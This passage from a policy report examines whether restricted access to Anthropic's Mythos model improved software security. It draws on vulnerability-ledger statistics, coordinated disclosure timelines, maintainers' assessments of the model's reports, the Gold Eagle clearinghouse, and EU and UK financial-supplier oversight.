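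Until Congress passes a reporting duty such as the one in the FRONTIER Act, a US warning to China may depend on whether the developer has told Washington. Even Australia, a close US ally, did not hear about the Medicare incident until nearly three months after it happened.

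## Can anyone show that restricted access makes shared systems safer?

Restricted access gives defenders a head start, but this is useful only if they fix flaws and install the fixes before it runs out. A developer could vet every customer perfectly and still achieve little if nobody repaired the flaws those customers found, so an outsider needs evidence about repairs as well as vetting.

### From a finding to an installed patch

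Nginx is a program that many websites use to answer visitors' requests. Anthropic lists CVE-2026-27654, a flaw in nginx, among those that its Claude models found. In some configurations, a request to copy or move a file can make nginx write past the end of its reserved memory if the destination in the request is too short. A finding like this normally goes through six steps.

| Step | What happens | What the public can see |
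|---|---|---|
| Candidate | The model reports a crash or a suspected flaw | The total number of candidates |
| Validation | An outside security firm reproduces the flaw and rates it, although Anthropic sends some reports without this check | A hash and a date |
| Report | The firm or Anthropic tells the software's maintainers privately | Severity ratings, but not the project's name |
| Patch | The maintainers release a fixed version | The new code, and often an advisory |
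| Publication | Anthropic reveals the finding | The project, the type of flaw and a document that matches the hash |
| Installation | Each operator updates its own machines | Very little, apart from scans of machines on the internet |

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, security researchers report a flaw privately and publish it later. Anthropic currently gives maintainers 90 days. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts this to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days. Once a patch is out, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

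Secrecy during this period depends on everyone's cooperation, because the labels researchers put on reports to limit who may read them have no legal force. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes two failures in October. Details of a flaw called php2shell leaked a day early, and a batch of Linux kernel bugs went to a public mailing list instead of the private one. AI tools can now turn published details into a working exploit within hours, so even a leak one day early matters.

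Patch installation is the hardest step to observe. Cisco published an advisory about a critical flaw in its Expressway communications gateways on 21 October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Cisco Expressway Flaw Exploited in Attacks*, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 20 November and gave federal agencies three days to patch it. The deadline suggests that some agencies had not yet installed the fix. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* warns that models are very good at spotting known flaws in unpatched systems.

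### The numbers in Anthropic's ledger

On 9 November, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck published a new analysis of Anthropic's public ledger of findings, which Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported. The counts are from 2 November, almost seven months after Project Glasswing began. The percentages in this table come from those counts.

| | Findings | Share of candidates | Share of ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
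| All candidates | 37,966 | 100% | |
| Listed in the ledger | 7,349 | 19.4% | 100% |
| Duplicates | 1,654 | 4.4% | 22.5% |
| Withdrawn | 419 | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Valid and unique, by Garrity's count | 5,276 | 13.9% | 71.8% |
| *of which* reported but not marked fixed | 4,866 | 12.8% | 66.2% |
| *of which* not yet reported | 193 | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| *of which* marked fixed | 217 | 0.6% | 3.0% |

The 4,866 reported findings are 92% of the 5,276 and about 13% of all candidates, but Infosecurity Magazine describes them as almost 13% of the 5,276. Fixed findings are 0.57% of the total, though the magazine puts them at less than 0.5%. Maintainers had fixed 4.3% of the 5,083 findings they had received, which is a fairer measure because nobody can fix a flaw they haven't heard about.

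Garrity's figure of 5,276 "valid" reports means only that Anthropic had not withdrawn these entries or marked them as duplicates. "Valid" is too strong a word, because Anthropic's dashboard, which counts reports slightly differently, shows that 3,225 of 5,087 reports (63%) went to maintainers without an independent check.

The dashboard also shows many more fixes, 629, or 12.4% of reports. Garrity found only 15 new fixes in the ledger between his September and November analyses and concluded that fixes had stalled. Over roughly the same period, the dashboard's count rose by 208, from 421 to 629.

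The most likely explanation is that the ledger marks a flaw as fixed only after Anthropic reveals it, while the dashboard also counts patches for findings that are still secret. If so, fixes haven't stalled, but outsiders can check only about a third of them and have to take Anthropic's word for the other 412.

### Why are there so few fixes?

Anthropic's main explanation is that people can't validate findings as fast as the model produces them. By 2 November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, or 17%. They confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 of these had gone to maintainers. Some of the rest are duplicates, but Anthropic says it also lacks the capacity to report many confirmed bugs.

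Anthropic's figure of 94.2% for the firms' confirmation rate includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. It shows that the model rarely reports bugs that don't exist, but not how often it finds new bugs worth fixing.

Maintainers have found the reports less impressive. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which lets open-source projects request a scan and sort through the findings themselves. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data for a huge number of other products, signed up and received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives his team's verdict:

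- five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity
- 36 were ordinary bugs
- three were not bugs
- one was completely wrong, and the suggested patch would have introduced the very flaw it warned about

Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks they far too often label bugs as vulnerabilities. He also complains about their length, and may leave the programme if the findings stay this trivial. Curl is a hard test because its code is unusually well checked and the team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. But the problem extends beyond curl. In September, Garrity compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

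Even good reports create work for maintainers. A press article reposted on longform.social quotes Anthropic as saying that some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Sending unchecked reports in bulk speeds up disclosure but moves the bottleneck from Anthropic's reviewers to maintainers, who may be volunteers.

### Is a low count a failure?

A low count of known patches does not by itself prove failure. Any report sent after 4 August was still within its 90-day limit on 2 November. The share of reported flaws with a known patch has also doubled from 6.1% (97 of 1,596) since Anthropic published its first figures on 22 May. Anthropic, quoted by SecurityWeek, says some projects fix flaws without an advisory, so the count probably misses some patches.

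Counting fixed flaws also gives each one equal weight. One of them let an attacker forge security certificates for any website and fool software that relied on wolfSSL, an encryption library. Fixing it may matter more than fixing a hundred minor flaws.

Garrity also criticizes Glasswing because attackers have exploited almost none of the flaws. This criticism is weak, because the project is meant to fix flaws before anyone exploits them. The low number of exploited flaws could mean that the project worked, or equally that attackers would never have bothered with these flaws, and we can't tell which from the ledger.

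The more serious problem is that the ledger provides little evidence about the effect of restricted access, because it covers open-source software, much of which Anthropic scanned itself. Companies such as Apple and JPMorganChase normally keep the results private when they use Mythos on their own code. Techzine reports that a separate product, Claude Security, had already helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. But that product ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model available to any enterprise customer, so the patches are evidence that AI helps defenders, not that restricting Mythos helped them.

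Some of the flaws would have been fixed anyway. Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 of them before Anthropic reported them. Stenberg thinks someone else with a capable model would probably have found the same problems if curl had not asked for the scan.

The timing is more worrying than the total. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models lag the best restricted ones by about eight months. If they are right, the head start that began on 7 April ends in early December. Five weeks before then, about 88% of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch.

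### The government clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. According to the Federal Register, the clearinghouse's tasks are to coordinate scanning so that organisations don't duplicate work, to find and validate flaws, and to coordinate and prioritise patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

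The White House launched the initiative on 14 July, 12 days late, under the name Gold Eagle. The White House did not say who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). On 17 August, CISA and the Treasury unveiled a tool that identifies duplicate reports and helps validate the rest (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Gold Eagle reports validated flaws to software makers through VINCE, a disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already used (Mondaq, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*).

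Removing duplicates is useful because almost a quarter of Anthropic's ledger entries duplicate its own findings, and several companies scanning the same code will produce many more. But Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix a flaw, and it doesn't give maintainers more time. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises were overblown, although the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

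The day after Trump signed his AI order, Senator Mark Warner objected that a purely voluntary regime would put the banking system at risk, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the order balanced innovation and safety well.

There is little evidence of what Gold Eagle has achieved. At the launch, the White House said the clearinghouse was already collecting reports, coordinating validation and helping to deploy patches, according to Mondaq's *White House Launches “GOLD EAGLE” AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026). There seem to be no public figures for how many flaws it has handled or how many of those have been fixed. Anthropic's ledger, despite its problems, gives outsiders much more information.

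In June, about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also launched an industry scheme called Akrites through the Linux Foundation. It gives important open-source projects a shared team to respond to reports, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). This addresses the shortage of maintainers' time more directly than another place to send reports would.

### Risks that the defence creates

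If thousands of organisations check their code with the same two or three models, they will tend to miss the same flaws. An attacker with a different model could search for the flaws they missed. The models may also suggest the same bad patch to many projects. Curl's maintainers noticed the patch that would have created a flaw, but a less experienced team might have accepted it. An automated system that installed bad patches everywhere could cause a failure on the scale of the CrowdStrike outage.

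Defenders can also lose a shared tool all at once, even without an attack. When Anthropic withdrew Fable and Mythos in June, every organisation that had built its security work around them lost access the same evening.

Validation delays also leave a few organisations holding a large store of unpatched flaws. On 2 November, about 28,400 of Anthropic's candidates had been neither sent to a maintainer nor reviewed by outsiders. If 94.2% of them were real, the store would contain about 26,700 bugs. If only 11% were vulnerabilities, as at curl, it would contain about 3,200, which would still be valuable to a thief. Neither rate is a good guide, because Anthropic prioritised the more serious findings for review and curl is unusually well tested.

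Anthropic, its six outside firms and now Gold Eagle each hold some of these secrets. The NSA's part in Gold Eagle may also worry foreign software makers, for the same reason as its early access to models.

Organisations outside the programmes get less protection. In 2014, a few companies received early notice of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a common encryption library. According to Hackaday, they then advertised that they were already safe while Linux distributions were unprepared. The same concern arose over Glasswing. Quartz (2026) reports that in May, Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks. Anthropic changed its terms that month to let partners share findings outside the programme.

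The executive order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Access alone may not help them much. A patch reveals the flaw it fixes, so when a large company's discovery leads to a patch, a hospital that takes three months to install updates could be in more danger than before.

### DORA and the UK's critical third parties regime

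Financial regulators have the most developed methods for identifying suppliers that many organisations share. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes financial firms keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. The register also covers subcontractors that support important functions. National supervisors collect the registers, and the EU's three financial supervisory authorities combine them to see where many firms depend on one supplier.

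The authorities can designate such a supplier as critical, based on how much damage its failure would cause and how easily firms could replace it. An overseer can then demand information, inspect the supplier's premises and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to provide information can face penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses, for up to six months. Critical suppliers don't have to follow the recommendations, but as a last resort supervisors can make banks stop using them.

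DORA's definition of a technology service is broad enough to cover an AI model that a bank uses through an API. But the first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, did not include Anthropic or OpenAI. It named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

The registers may also omit indirect dependence. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, its register will list Amazon and might list Anthropic as a subcontractor. If the bank's software supplier uses Claude to write patches, the model may not appear in the register. A supervisor could see hundreds of banks with different software suppliers and not realise that most of those suppliers rely on one model.

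The UK's critical third parties regime also took effect in January 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority then oversee the supplier's services to financial firms. The supplier must map the people, technology and subcontractors behind those services, test how it would cope with severe disruption, and report major incidents. The Treasury could designate an AI developer, but a year after the regime began, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers.

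Both regimes focus on resilience. An overseer could ask Anthropic what would happen to British or European banks if Mythos suddenly became unavailable, which would be a good question after June, but it would have less reason to ask who else could use the model. Neither regime covers suppliers' services to hospitals or water companies.

### What financial authorities have said about Mythos

Central banks and finance ministries took an interest in Mythos early. In the spring, Anthropic prepared to brief the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, on the flaws Mythos had found in financial infrastructure. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, had asked for the briefing, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. The European Central Bank, the US Federal Reserve and several Asian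 regulators were also monitoring the model.

Kevin Warsh told senators at his confirmation hearing to chair the Federal Reserve that the Fed needed to be proactive about cyber risks from AI models. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told a House committee on 1 December that the Fed was working closely with banks to understand how they use AI models to find and patch flaws (Bracken (2026), in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had released a framework in November for how banks use AI.

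The officials at the December hearing mostly described their efforts rather than results. An outsider couldn't tell from their answers whether banks now patch faster, or how many banks depend on the same model. Some of their agencies' own defences are also in question. A week before the hearing, an intruder had got into systems at the Treasury's financial crimes unit. Bracken does not connect this breach with Gold Eagle, but it shows that the department leading the clearinghouse is itself a target.

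### Measures an outsider could track

No single number would show whether shared systems are safer, but several could help.

| Measure | Where the data could come from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time from report to patch | Disclosure ledgers, advisories and public code | Maintainers may fix easy bugs first, or fix flaws without an advisory |
| Time from patch to installation | Scans of machines on the internet; reports from operators | Scans can't see internal machines, and some systems don't show their true version |
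| Coverage of critical software | A published list of important projects, with the date of each scan | Someone has to choose the list, and a scan may be superficial |
| Share of reports that maintainers confirm | Maintainers' public verdicts | Standards differ between projects and change over time |
| Number of flaws that attackers exploit | CISA's catalogue; private trackers such as VulnCheck's | It includes only attacks that someone detected |
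| Gap between large and small organisations | Installation times by size and sector | Large organisations already patched faster |

Anthropic's dashboard gives a rough indication of coverage by reporting findings in 680 open-source projects. But it doesn't show how many critical projects Anthropic has not scanned, or which ones it scanned without finding anything. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws within 24 hours. This should improve the data on exploitation, though the reports themselves go to public authorities.

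The count of exploited flaws comes closest to measuring harm. VulnCheck's report on the first half of 2026, summarised in Open Source Security (2026), found that the number of recorded flaws had risen substantially but the number that attackers exploited was not growing year on year. Restricted access might have contributed to this, but attackers may also not have needed new flaws. The AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC has recorded since September used known weaknesses.

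A fairer test would compare similar projects. Anthropic has more candidates than it can validate, so it could randomly choose which of two similar projects to handle first. Outsiders could then count how many serious flaws other researchers or attackers found in each group over the next six months. Exploited flaws are rare, so the test would need many projects. It would also measure the value of AI scanning, not of restricting the model, because the restriction would benefit both groups equally.

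To learn what the head start achieved, a body such as AISI could wait for an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview and run it on the April 2026 and current versions of important programs. If the model can exploit a flaw only in the April version, maintainers fixed it in time. AISI could then scan the internet to estimate how many machines still run the old version. Maintainers would have fixed some of the flaws without Glasswing, so the result would be an upper limit on what restricted access achieved.
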